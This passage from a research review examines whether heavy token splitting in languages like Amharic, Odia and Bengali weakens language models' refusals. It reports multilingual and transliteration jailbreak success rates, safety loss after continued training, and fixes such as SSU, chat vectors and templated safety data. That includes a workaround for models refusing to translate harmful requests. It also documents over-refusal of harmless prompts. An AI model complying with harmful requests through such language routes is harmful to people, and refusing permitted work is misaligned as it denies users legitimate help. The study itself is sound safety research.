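Pattnayak and Chowdhuri limited every answer to 200 tokens, which at Llama's tokens-per-word rates is about 160 words of English but only 12 of Odia. The human annotators' instructions list incomplete answers as ambiguous, and GPT-4o also labelled a Kannada answer ambiguous because it was incomplete. Some of the ambiguous answers in Odia (33.4% for Llama 3.1) may only have been cut off. If so, token splitting changed the measured result without changing whether the model refuses.

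Refusal rates do not fit the hypothesis either. It predicts fewer refusals in heavily split languages, but IndicSafe found more in Odia. Many were over-refusals. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless Punjabi prompts, and Qwen1.5 7B refused 33.6% of the harmless Hindi ones. Weak models seem to refuse erratically in languages they handle badly, whereas the hypothesis concerns failures to refuse harmful prompts.

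### Changing the script but not the language

Transliteration writes the same words in another script, so it changes a request's tokens but not its language or content. Ifebi and colleagues included this comparison in Minionese, a test of 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. They gave three small models the requests in plain translation and in transliteration. The table shows the share of requests the models did not refuse.

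| Language | Model | Usual script | Transliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Aya Expanse 8B | 14% | 98% |
| Hindi | Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 99% |
| Yoruba | Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 0% |

The Korean and Hindi results suggest that changing how a language is written can greatly affect refusals, even in a language where the model otherwise refuses harmful requests fairly reliably. They do not show that the number of tokens is the cause, because transliteration also produces spellings the model has rarely seen, and Ifebi and colleagues give no token counts. Latin spelling does not always lead to heavy splitting. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports 2.7 to 3.0 tokens per word for Nepali in Latin letters with the tokenizers of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, far fewer than Llama uses for Odia in its own script.

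Ifebi and colleagues count every answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker. They removed garbled answers and answers in the wrong language, but not irrelevant ones, so an off-topic answer from a model that failed to understand transliterated Korean would count toward the 98% success rate.

The Yoruba result looks like an error. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so transliteration should have changed little, yet the rate fell from 75% to 0%. Qwen's rate for transliterated Russian is also odd. It is 48 percentage points below the English baseline, so that baseline must be at least 48%, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that the same model refused 89.5% of harmful English requests. The three models show broadly similar patterns, but they all received the same machine-made text.

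Ifebi and colleagues argue that transliteration destroys the model's representation of harm before it can affect refusal. But their hidden-state measurements come from plain translations, so this remains a conjecture.

Unusual segmentation can weaken refusals in English too, which shows that segmentation can matter by itself. Unusual spelling can have a similar effect. Ordinary Amharic differs because the tokenizer splits a given word in much the same way during training and in use, so the model has at least some chance to learn from the fragments.

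### Comparisons that hold one factor fixed

In Ivanova's tests, Qwen2.5-14B complied with harmful requests far more often in Bashkir and Tajik than in Belarusian. All three languages use Cyrillic, so neither the script nor the length of its UTF-8 encoding can explain the difference.

Tokenizers can split languages that share a script to different degrees. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found that Bashkir needs between 2.92 and 7.80 tokens per word, depending on the tokenizer. Turkish also builds long words from many parts, but its fertility varied much less across tokenizers, so the study attributes Bashkir's wide range to its scarcity of text. The closest available estimate for Belarusian comes from its relative Ukrainian, which takes 3.62 tokens per word on Qwen3 according to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European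 Languages* (2026). Qwen may split Bashkir more than Belarusian. If it does, the comparison would fit both the splitting hypothesis and a simple lack of data.

Bengali and Swahili offer a clearer contrast. Roy and colleagues found that Bengali needs about 4.5 times as many tokens as English on Qwen2.5. Somide measured 2.51 tokens per word for Swahili on Qwen3, about twice the English figure. The two Qwen tokenizers can be treated as interchangeable here, since *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* found that they produced identical tokens for 1,000 texts. If splitting were the main cause of weaker refusals, Bengali should have a higher attack success rate than Swahili.

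| Model | Requests | Incoherent answers count as | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | Successful attacks | 22.2% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MultiJail | Successful attacks | 34.9% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | MultiJail | Successful attacks | 14.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | Not harmful | 44.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | Not harmful | 54.0% | 45.0% |

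The MultiJail rates come from Qin and colleagues and the HarmBench rates from Atil and colleagues.

Most of Qwen3-8B's Swahili answers were nonsense, so its result may not contradict the splitting hypothesis as it appears to. In the distillation study, which used the same model and requests, 87% of the Swahili answers were irrelevant or incoherent. That leaves at most about 8% that were harmful, a smaller share than in Bengali if most of the Bengali failures were actually harmful.

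Llama 3 8B provides better evidence. The same study classed 41% of its Swahili answers as unsafe, even without counting incoherent ones, compared with a total of 14.0% for Bengali. But Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse in Bengali than in Swahili on HarmBench. Which language is less safe depends on the model, the requests and the scoring rule, so any effect of token splitting is too weak to make Bengali consistently less safe.

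Models with the same tokenizer can also differ a lot in how often they fail. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), a study of the gap between English and Bengali, notes that its ten models share only four vocabularies. In Qin and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 7B failed on 34.9% of the Bengali requests and Qwen3-8B on 22.2%. On HarmBench, the 14B version of Qwen2.5 failed about a third as often in Bengali as the 7B version. The tokens were the same in each case, so the differences must come from the models' size or training.

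The reverse comparison is between two tokenizers on the same language. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate for harmful Amharic requests was 63 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B's. It seems that Gemma refuses more reliably in low-resource languages generally, and that its large-vocabulary tokenizer explains at most part of the gap in Amharic. Gemma also led by 48 points in Swahili, which Gemma 4's tokenizer splits only slightly less than Llama 3.1's does (2.08 tokens per word against 2.46). In Khmer, which tokenizers usually split heavily, its lead was only 30 points.

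Tokenizers split Amharic far more than Hausa, but most of the models that Akinode and colleagues compared gave more harmful answers in Hausa. Native speakers found many more deflections in Amharic. Heavy splitting may therefore prevent useful answers more than it prevents refusals, in which case Amharic would look safer by its harmful-answer rate than by its refusal rate.

### An experiment that would isolate fertility

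Researchers could test directly whether heavy token splitting weakens refusals by training several models from scratch, varying only how the tokenizer splits one language. Amharic would suit this test well because its characters do not trigger the word-splitting rule that breaks up Nepali and Khmer. Researchers could therefore control its fertility just by adding or removing merges.

One tokenizer would have thousands of Amharic merges and the other almost none. The second could fill its spare vocabulary slots with tokens for a script absent from the training text, which would keep the vocabularies equal in size. Both tokenizers would then split English identically. The models would have the same number of parameters and train on the same documents and safety examples. Because splitting Amharic into more tokens requires more computing, a third model should use the tokenizer with more Amharic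 merges and get the same extra computing, much as Regmi and colleagues did for Nepali.

Native speakers would have to check the requests and label the answers, and the length limit would have to be in words rather than tokens. The test would also need ordinary comprehension questions and matched harmless requests to catch over-refusal. Distinguishing a 40% refusal rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence takes nearly 400 requests per model. Each tokenizer would also need several training runs to rule out chance differences between runs.

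If the model with finer token splitting refused less and also understood Amharic less well, the problem would lie in reassembling words from their tokens. If it refused less but understood Amharic equally well, the problem would lie in the link between meaning and refusal. Equal refusal rates would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, at least for models of that size. Repeating the experiment with Amharic examples in the safety training would show whether splitting also makes refusals harder to learn.

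Training so many models is expensive. Adding Amharic tokens to an existing model costs far less, but the new tokens need further training before they are useful, and that training can itself change how often the model refuses.

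## What vocabulary extension does to requests and refusals

Vocabulary extension adds tokens for a new language to a finished model's tokenizer, and developers then train the model further on plain text. If splitting words into many tokens weakens refusals, the extended model should refuse more harmful requests in that language. But its safety training predates the new tokens, so it could also refuse fewer. No one appears to have measured refusals before and after an extension with everything else held fixed, so the evidence is indirect.

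### Adding ten thousand tokens

Yamaguchi and colleagues followed the standard procedure in ElChat, their method for adapting a chat model using only plain text in the new language. Developers often have to rely on plain text because instruction data is scarce. For example, the Aya Dataset, a large multilingual collection of instructions, has only 472 hand-made examples in Burmese.

The researchers adapted Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu, one language at a time:

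1. Train an auxiliary tokenizer with 50,000 tokens on text in the new language, using byte-pair encoding as the original tokenizer does.
2. Add its 10,000 most frequent tokens that the original vocabulary lacks.
3. Enlarge the model's input and output tables by 10,000 rows each.
4. Start each new row at the average of the rows for the old tokens that used to spell the same text.
5. Continue pre-training on text in the new language.

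The input table gives each token the vector that enters the first layer. The output table is used at the other end, to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. With *V* for the original vocabulary, *H* for the length of a row and *k* for the number of new tokens, both tables grow in the same way:

$$\mathbf{E}, \mathbf{O} \in \mathbb{R}^{|V| \times H} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathbf{E}', \mathbf{O}' \in \mathbb{R}^{(|V|+k) \times H}$$

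In Llama 3.1 8B a row has 4,096 numbers, so 10,000 tokens add about 82 million parameters, or 1% of the model.

If the original tokenizer splits the new token *v* into the old tokens *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>m</sub>, the new rows start at

$$\mathbf{e}'_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{e}_{t_i} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{o}'_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{o}_{t_i}$$

Continued pre-training then minimises the ordinary next-token loss, counted over all of the text.

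Yamaguchi and colleagues trained each model on 500 million tokens. They changed only the two tables and the first and last two layers, and froze the layers in between. The adapted models ran two to six times as fast in the new languages.

Smaller languages may not have that much text. Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras (2026), in *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs*, worked out ways to extend a vocabulary with about 30,000 sentences, or 10 megabytes, of text. They aimed to make the model faster while keeping its performance close to that of the unextended model.

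### One word, from nine tokens to one

The Amharic word ወተት (*wetet*, "milk") has three characters and therefore nine bytes. None of the eight merges in the toy tokenizer built earlier applies to it, so it takes nine tokens. Suppose that developers add the whole word as one token, and that each row of the input table has just two numbers:

| Byte | Times in the word | Row | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
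| E1 | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 89 | 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 4) |
| 8B | 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 88 | 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| B0 | 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| B5 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The contributions add up to (9, 9). Dividing by nine gives (1, 1), the new row's starting value. The model now receives the word as one vector instead of nine.

An average ignores order, so the new tokens for ልብ ("heart") and ብል ("moth"), which contain the same two characters in reverse order, start with identical rows. The same would happen to *tea* and *eat* if a tokenizer spelled English letter by letter. Before the extension, the model could distinguish the two Amharic words because it read their bytes in sequence. Immediately afterwards it cannot, and must learn the difference from the new text.

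Partial overlap is much more common. Every character in the main Ethiopic block of Unicode starts with the byte E1 and has one of only six second bytes. Amharic rows averaged from single bytes would therefore all start close together. Real tokenizers usually have some longer Amharic pieces, which spreads the rows out somewhat.

The output table behaves differently. A token's score is the product of its output row and the final hidden state **h**, so a new token starts with the average of its pieces' scores:

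$$\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{o}'_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{o}_{t_i}$$

When the model is about to write "milk", only the first byte, E1, should score highly. If E1 scores 9 and the other bytes score 0, the new token starts at 3 × 9 / 9 = 3, which makes it about 400 times less probable than E1. Until training raises that score, the model will keep writing its answers byte by byte. An extension therefore changes answers, including refusals, only gradually, but it changes requests at once because the tokenizer converts every incoming request into new tokens.

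### New tokens and old safety training

The safety fine-tuning data did not contain the new tokens, so the model did not learn to link them to refusals. After the extension, a harmful Amharic request can trigger a refusal only if the new tokens produce a state in the later layers that already triggers refusals. Continued pre-training helps indirectly, because a new token's embedding has to encode some of a word's meaning for the model to predict what comes next. But the pre-training loss does not reward refusals, and plain text contains few examples of them.

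ElChat keeps the middle layers frozen. Kompella and Mahajan found that the harm signal in Sarvam-30B's middle layers was similar across languages, while the change associated with refusal occurred mostly in the last layers. If Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 work the same way, extending the vocabulary leaves harm detection intact but changes its input and how the last two layers use its output.

Vocabulary extension could have two opposite effects, though both are inferences that no experiment has tested. If a model misread fragmented words, whole-word tokens could help it recognize harmful requests. If it had learned to refuse from the fragments, the new tokens would break that association until someone repeated the safety training. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B rarely refused harmful requests in Amharic but usually did in Thai, so extension could reduce refusals more in Thai.

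Results on harmless tasks suggest that the second effect is a real possibility. Yamaguchi and colleagues also adapted Qwen3 14B, which officially supports Bengali and Telugu but not Amharic. The adapted model improved in Amharic but got worse in Bengali and Telugu at translation, reading comprehension and general knowledge, by up to 18 percentage points. Further training without new tokens mostly left those abilities intact. Replacing tokens that a model has already learned well can evidently weaken its abilities, and it could weaken refusals too.

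### Seven languages without a refusal test

ElChat comes with three safety tests in the target languages, but none of them tests refusal, so a model could do well on all three and still comply with every harmful request. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test of whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate consist of hateful and harmless sentences, and the score reflects how often the model assigns higher probability to the harmless ones.

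Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained versions on the same text without adding tokens. Comparing these with the extended versions comes closest to isolating the effect of the new tokens. The scores below are averages over the seven languages, and higher is better.

| Test | Model | Original | Training only | New tokens and training | Full ElChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
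| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| ToxiGen | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| ImplicitHate | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ImplicitHate | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

On the two hate-speech tests, training alone raised the scores, and adding new tokens raised them further. The further rise may not reflect a safety benefit. The tests compare the probabilities of whole sentences, and adding tokens changes how every sentence is split, which could shift the scores by itself. A model with no preference either way would presumably score about 0.5, so a rise from 0.09 to 0.20 may only mean that the tested model's preferences weakened.

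Qwen3's results in Bengali give a more concrete reason for doubt. The model's general-knowledge score fell by up to 18 points while its ToxiGen score rose from 0.13 to 0.25. It seems unlikely to have become more careful about hate speech in a language it had just become worse at.

With training only, Llama scored 0.94 on TruthfulQA in Sinhala, 0.80 in Burmese and 0.00 in both Amharic and Tamil. Such similar training is very unlikely to have made the model almost perfectly truthful in one language and never truthful in another. It would get scores like these if it tended to choose the same answer position, but Yamaguchi and colleagues do not examine that possibility.

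Even the comparison with the training-only versions does not fully isolate the effect of vocabulary extension. If both versions were trained on 500 million tokens, the extended one was trained on more Amharic text. Regmi and colleagues had the same problem with Nepali.

On the English benchmark IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, Qwen2.5 scored 0.70 before adaptation. It averaged 0.37 after training without new tokens and 0.40 after training with them. Llama fell from 0.73 to 0.30 without new tokens and 0.34 with them. The damage to chat behaviour therefore came from the continued training, and the new tokens did not add to it. Models also learn refusal late, from examples, so they may lose it just as easily.

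Testing this would be fairly easy because the adapted models are public. Researchers could give harmful Amharic and Bengali requests to the original, training-only and extended versions and have native speakers label the answers.

Even a good result would not apply to many languages. Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded languages written in Latin letters because these languages are less affected by heavy splitting and usually gain less from new tokens. This leaves out Zulu and Yoruba, which had some of the highest attack success rates.

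### Continued training without new tokens

In a second study, on a method called Source-Shielded Updates (SSU), Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how continued training affects safety when the vocabulary stays the same. They trained the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2's chat model on 200 million tokens of plain text in Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo, then averaged the models' scores on a suite of English safety tests.

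SSU protects the parameters that matter most for what the model can already do. It first runs 500 examples of the original English instruction data through the model. For each weight θ<sub>ij</sub>, which connects input feature *j* to output *i*, it multiplies the size of the weight by the overall strength of the feature on those examples, then adds up each column:

$$s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad S_j = \sum_i s_{ij}$$

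SSU freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals and trains the rest. Suppose one column has weights of 0.5 and −1.5 and a feature of strength 2, while another has weights of 3 and 0 and a feature of strength 1. Adding the absolute weights in each column and multiplying by the feature's strength gives totals of 4 and 3, so SSU would freeze the first column, even though the second has the larger weights.

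The table also includes AdaLoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The reading scores come from a multiple-choice test in the new languages, where random guessing would score 0.25.

| Training | English safety, 7B | English safety, 13B | Reading, 7B | Reading, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.334 | 0.374 |
| All parameters | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.393 | 0.492 |
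| AdaLoRA | 0.824 | 0.799 | 0.318 | 0.365 |
| Random half of the columns frozen | 0.835 | 0.783 | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| SSU | 0.850 | 0.805 | 0.403 | 0.486 |

Training all the parameters on ordinary web text made both models less safe in English. SSU prevented nearly all of that loss in the smaller model and most of it in the larger one, and the models learned about as much of the new languages as they did with full training. AdaLoRA also preserved much of the safety score, but the models' reading did not measurably improve. Freezing random columns prevented over half of the loss in both models, so part of SSU's benefit comes from changing less of the model, and the rest from choosing what to protect.

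The amount of training text also matters. Full training lowered the 7B model's score to 0.816, but only to 0.835 when Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the Igbo text to a tenth.

The size of the loss did not correspond to the language's script. In the 13B model, the loss was largest after training on Hausa, which uses Latin letters (0.657), and smallest after Amharic (0.792). In the 7B model, it was largest after Nepali and smallest after Igbo. These are single runs on different texts, so the order may mean little.

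Newer models may also be less fragile. OLMo 3 7B scored 0.786 before training on Igbo, 0.778 after full training and 0.781 with SSU, so there was little loss for SSU to prevent.

Adapted models sometimes answer English questions partly in the new language, which could confuse an automated safety judge. This happened in 1.0% of the 7B model's answers with SSU, compared with 16.9% for a rival method that chooses parameters by their usefulness for the new text. That method also had one of the lowest safety scores, 0.795, so some of the measured loss in safety may reflect mixed-language answers rather than more compliance with harmful requests.

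All these safety scores are for English requests. They show that learning Amharic can weaken a model's English refusals, but not whether the model now refuses more or fewer requests in Amharic. SSU could preserve English refusals perfectly and still leave the Amharic gap unchanged.

### Harmless lessons in a new language

Instruction data in the new language can do more damage than plain text. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama 3 chat model, without adding tokens, on harmless instructions and answers in Newari, a language of Nepal with very little text online. They then tested the model with 100 harmful requests in each language and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

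The model gave unsafe answers to 32% of the requests in English and 44% in Newari. In the earlier distillation experiment, the original Llama 3 8B answered about 3% of a different set of English requests unsafely, so the training probably weakened the model's English refusals considerably. An OpenAI model fine-tuned on harmless examples in an invented language gave unsafe answers to 7% of requests in English and 31% in the invented language.

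Upadhayay and Behzadan conclude that safety training depends on the language. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because earlier studies they cite found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without a new language. The training data may explain the difference between the two languages. If nearly every Newari example shows the model doing as asked, the model is unlikely to learn from them that it should refuse some Newari requests.

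From about layer 25 of 32 onward, the model preferred English tokens more strongly when its answer was safe than when it was unsafe. This correlation fits the idea that the model's refusals are tied to writing English, but a model that refuses in English will show more English tokens simply because of the language it is writing in.

### Putting the chat behaviour back

If continued training erases learned behaviour, developers can try to restore it from the original model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, do this by subtraction. A chat vector is the difference between the parameters of a chat model and those of the base model it came from. Developers train the base model on the new language and then add the difference:

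$$\boldsymbol{\tau} = \boldsymbol{\theta}_{\text{chat}} - \boldsymbol{\theta}_{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \boldsymbol{\theta}_{\text{new}} = \boldsymbol{\theta}_{\text{adapted}} + \lambda\,\boldsymbol{\tau}$$

The strength λ is normally 1. If a parameter is 2.0 in the base model, 2.3 in the chat model and 2.1 after training on Chinese, the new value is 2.1 + 0.3 = 2.4.

Huang and colleagues tested this with two Llama models adapted to Chinese, using 200 prompts from each of seven safety categories. GPT-3.5 judged the answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers in two categories and the share of all answers on the safety test that were in Chinese.

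| Model | Version | Insults | Crime | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese Llama | Chinese chat examples only | 66.0% | 37.5% | 99.9% |
| Traditional Chinese Llama | Chat vector only | 13.5% | 8.0% | 62.6% |
| Traditional Chinese Llama | Both | 7.5% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Chinese chat examples only | 5.0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Chat vector only | 2.5% | 0.5% | 20.9% |
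| Chinese-LLaMA | Chat vector only, half strength | 47.5% | 17.0% | 99.9% |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Both, vector at half strength | 1.5% | 0.5% | 100% |

The chat vector made the first model much safer, even though it came from a model Meta had trained mainly in English. In Chinese-LLaMA, however, the vector alone mostly produced answers in the wrong language, as English-only refusal training sometimes did in Krasnodębska and colleagues' smaller model. With the vector at half strength, Chinese-LLaMA answered in Chinese but was often unsafe.

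Only the combination with Chinese chat examples produced responses that were both safe and reliably in Chinese. GPT-4 wrote about 80,000 such examples for the first model. GPT-4 writes Chinese well, but the same approach would be much less dependable for Tigrinya or Bashkir.

Extended vocabularies create a further difficulty, because the chat vector has no rows for tokens that neither original model had. Huang and colleagues applied the method to Breeze, a Chinese model whose vocabulary differs in size from that of its parent, Mistral 7B, and had to leave out the input and output embedding tables. The vector can then restore the shared layers, but it doesn't correct the embeddings for the new language's tokens. The researchers tested Breeze on general questions but not on safety.

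The method also requires a published base model, which some developers withhold. Yamaguchi and colleagues designed ElChat for this situation. They extend and train the chat model itself, then merge its layers with those of the original:

$$\mathbf{W}_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\mathbf{W}_{\text{original}} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\mathbf{W}_{\text{adapted}}$$

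Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights. If they are nearly parallel, the result is close to an ordinary weighted average. Yamaguchi and colleagues set α to 0.7 for the first and last layers and 0.5 for the layers next to them. Merging affects only these four layers, because the remaining layers had not changed and the two tables no longer matched in size.

ElChat then copies the original rows for the special tokens that mark where each turn of a conversation starts and ends. Continued training on plain text, which never contains these markers, makes the model less likely to produce them. On IFEval, the adapted Llama averaged 0.47 with both steps, 0.34 without merging and 0.39 without copying. Chat vectors reached 0.38.

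Copying the markers might matter particularly for refusals, because Zhao and colleagues found that the hidden state at the last marker after a request reflects whether the model will refuse. Merging should also help, since it moves the model back towards one that had safety training. But merging lowered the scores on ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, so those scores could move in the opposite direction from refusals, which is another reason not to use them as a substitute for measuring refusals.

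### Extended models with a refusal test

The best refusal result for an extended model is in Thai. In *Why Not Transform Chat Large Language Models to Non-English?*, Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) added Thai tokens to Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model and trained it on 11 billion tokens of Thai, then on translations between Thai and English. In the last stage, the model learned to answer a Thai request by translating it into English, answering in English, and translating the answer into Thai.

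The English answers for that last stage came from the original Llama 2 chat model, which had responded to about 50,000 ordinary instructions. Geng and colleagues also trained a version on GPT-4's answers instead. They gave the models the AdvBench requests in a Google translation, as Yong and colleagues had done with GPT-4, and people judged the responses:

| Model | Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
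|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 chat | English | 0.58% | 99.23% | 0.19% |
| Extended, trained on Llama 2's answers | Thai | 2.69% | 94.61% | 2.69% |
| Extended, trained on GPT-4's answers | Thai | 31.15% | 63.46% | 5.38% |
| GPT-4 | Thai | 10.38% | 85.96% | 3.66% |

A model can still refuse frequently after its vocabulary is extended. The result doesn't show that Thai tokens can trigger a refusal, because the model translates the request into English before it answers or refuses. The new tokens only have to carry enough meaning for the translation.

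The comparison between the two extended versions is more informative, because they had the same new tokens but one gave harmful answers more than eleven times as often as the other. The source of the fine-tuning answers mattered far more here than any effect the extension could have had. Geng and colleagues froze the original weights and trained added matrices alongside them. Their analysis suggests that training on the model's own answers makes these matrices contribute less on tasks the original model could already do, which preserves its earlier behaviour. Answers from a stronger model do not have this effect. Similarly, o1-mini's careful answers made its student models less safe in the distillation study.

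Other regional models provide less evidence. Yamaguchi and colleagues list the SeaLLMs family for Southeast Asia and Typhoon for Thai among the projects that extended a vocabulary. Deng and colleagues found encouragingly low rates of harmful answers for SeaLLM-v2 in Thai and Javanese. But with no version without the added tokens for comparison, the extra training text or the safety data could explain these rates equally well. Sarvam-M does not belong in this group because it uses borrowed merges.

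Translated AdvBench requests may also make these models look safer than they are. *ThaiSafetyBench* (2026) contains 1,954 malicious prompts written in Thai, some specific to Thai culture and society. The culture-specific attacks succeeded more often than general ones, and open models did worse than closed ones overall. A model that answers by way of English could have particular trouble with culture-specific prompts, since a local expression can lose its harmful meaning in translation.

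### Other ways to reduce splitting

Yamaguchi and colleagues mention several alternatives to adding embedding rows by simple averaging that also change how a model reads a language. These include replacing part or all of the vocabulary and using hypernetworks, which are separate networks that predict suitable rows for a new tokenizer.

Adapters are the most interesting for refusals, because they can leave the chat model's own layers untouched. An adapter of this kind learns how to mix the old rows into each new one:

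$$\mathbf{e}'_v = \sum_{t \in V} a_{v,t}\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

Plain averaging is the special case in which *a*<sub>v,t</sub> is the share of the word's pieces that are token *t*. With learned weights, "heart" and "moth" can have different rows. If the frozen layers retain all the effects of safety training, the adapter only has to convert requests into a form those layers can already process. That argument is plausible, but no one appears to have tested refusals with any of these methods.

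Tokenizers trained for parity avoid mismatched safety training because the model uses the same tokens from the start of pre-training, but they can't repair an existing model. The comparison of parity-aware with standard byte-pair encoding covered compression and accuracy, but not refusals.

Byte-level models read bytes directly instead of using a learned vocabulary, so no language is penalized for being rare in a tokenizer's sample. UTF-8 still uses more bytes per character for some scripts than for others. The Amharic sentence in the earlier worked example takes 21 bytes and its English translation takes 11, a premium of 1.9 compared with 4.75 under the toy tokenizer. A byte-level model also has to assemble every word from small pieces, in English as well as in Amharic, and learns its refusals that way from the start. If fragmentation by itself prevented refusals, such a model should refuse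 badly even in English. Testing this would be informative, but the jailbreak studies have all used models with ordinary subword tokenizers.

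## Methods for extending refusals to more languages

Developers can extend refusals to a new language by adding safety examples, changing what training rewards, retraining the parts of the model that handle refusals, or checking requests and answers with a separate program. The training methods below don't change the tokenizer's vocabulary, so any improvement in a heavily split script occurs without reducing the splitting.

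Attack success rates are hard to compare across studies. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports an average rate of 3.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, before any extra training, in MultiJail's nine non-English languages. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 21.0% for the same model across all ten languages. The two studies used different judges, and Yang and colleagues probably counted incoherent answers as successful attacks. The rates below are therefore comparable only within the same study.

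### Safety examples built from templates

Translating safety data runs into an odd obstacle, which is that a well-trained model often refuses to translate a harmful request. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes a way round this:

1. A language model finds the words that make an English request harmful and replaces them with labelled blanks. In a harmless example, "How do I bake croissants for Easter?" would become "How do I bake PASTRY for HOLIDAY?"
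2. The model translates the rest of the sentence, leaves the blanks alone, and writes two paraphrases.
3. It fills the blanks in the new language with harmful terms, harmless terms, or local groups, events and institutions from a fact sheet about the culture.
4. A second model checks the templates and the finished requests.

The researchers applied this to 2,500 English requests across 44 languages and kept everything derived from 500 of the requests for testing. They also tested on 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages, 16 of which were not in the training data.

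The harmless versions have almost the same wording as the harmful ones, so a model cannot succeed by refusing every sentence of a certain form. Refusals made up about 11% of the fine-tuning mix, helpful answers to harmless requests 16%, and ordinary instructions the rest. The researchers then applied DPO to the model's own answers. The fine-tuned Apertus model rarely gave a harmful answer to learn from, so 91% of its preference pairs concerned harmless requests, and this stage mostly corrected over-refusal.

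The table shows average rates on the HarmBench versions, along with scores on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

| Model | Training | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | None | 10.3% | 10.3% | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| Apertus 8B | Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 13.4% | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| Apertus 8B | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 61.7 | 51.4 |
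| Olmo 3 7B | None | 21.5% | 2.7% | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Fine-tuning | 4.3% | 28.4% | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 15.9% | 4.5% | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 1.7% | 14.1% | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 63.6 | 68.5 |

The method works, but all three models became worse at mathematics, and Olmo still refused far more harmless requests than before. The ordinary instructions in the mix limited the damage. When the researchers trained the base version of Apertus on the safety data alone, its knowledge score after both stages was 47.0, compared with 58.9 with the full mix.

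The over-refusal figures may be too high. Native or fluent raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some of the measured over-refusals may be reasonable. The training may also have taught the models to answer some requests that people would consider harmful. Most of the over-refusals after the first stage were partial or hedged answers rather than outright refusals.

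The per-language results bear on the question of token splitting. They show attack success rates before and after both stages of training:

| Language | Script | In training | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Ethiopic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 3.6% |
| Thai | Thai | Yes | 10.5% → 1.1% | 35.9% → 3.0% | 20.2% → 1.6% |
| Yoruba | Latin | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 15.7% → 2.6% | 20.4% → 2.4% |
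| Armenian | Armenian | No | 12.2% → 1.1% | 5.4% → 4.3% | 8.3% → 2.3% |
| Georgian | Georgian | No | 13.7% → 1.3% | 6.3% → 1.9% | 21.3% → 2.2% |
| Hausa | Latin | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
| Zulu | Latin | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 26.9% → 6.4% |

In Apertus and Llama, refusals transferred better to Armenian and Georgian than to Hausa and Zulu, even though Hausa and Zulu use the Latin alphabet, which tokenizers usually split into fewer tokens. Armenian and Georgian probably have more text on the web, which would explain the difference better than token splitting does. Refusals in Amharic also improved greatly in both models.

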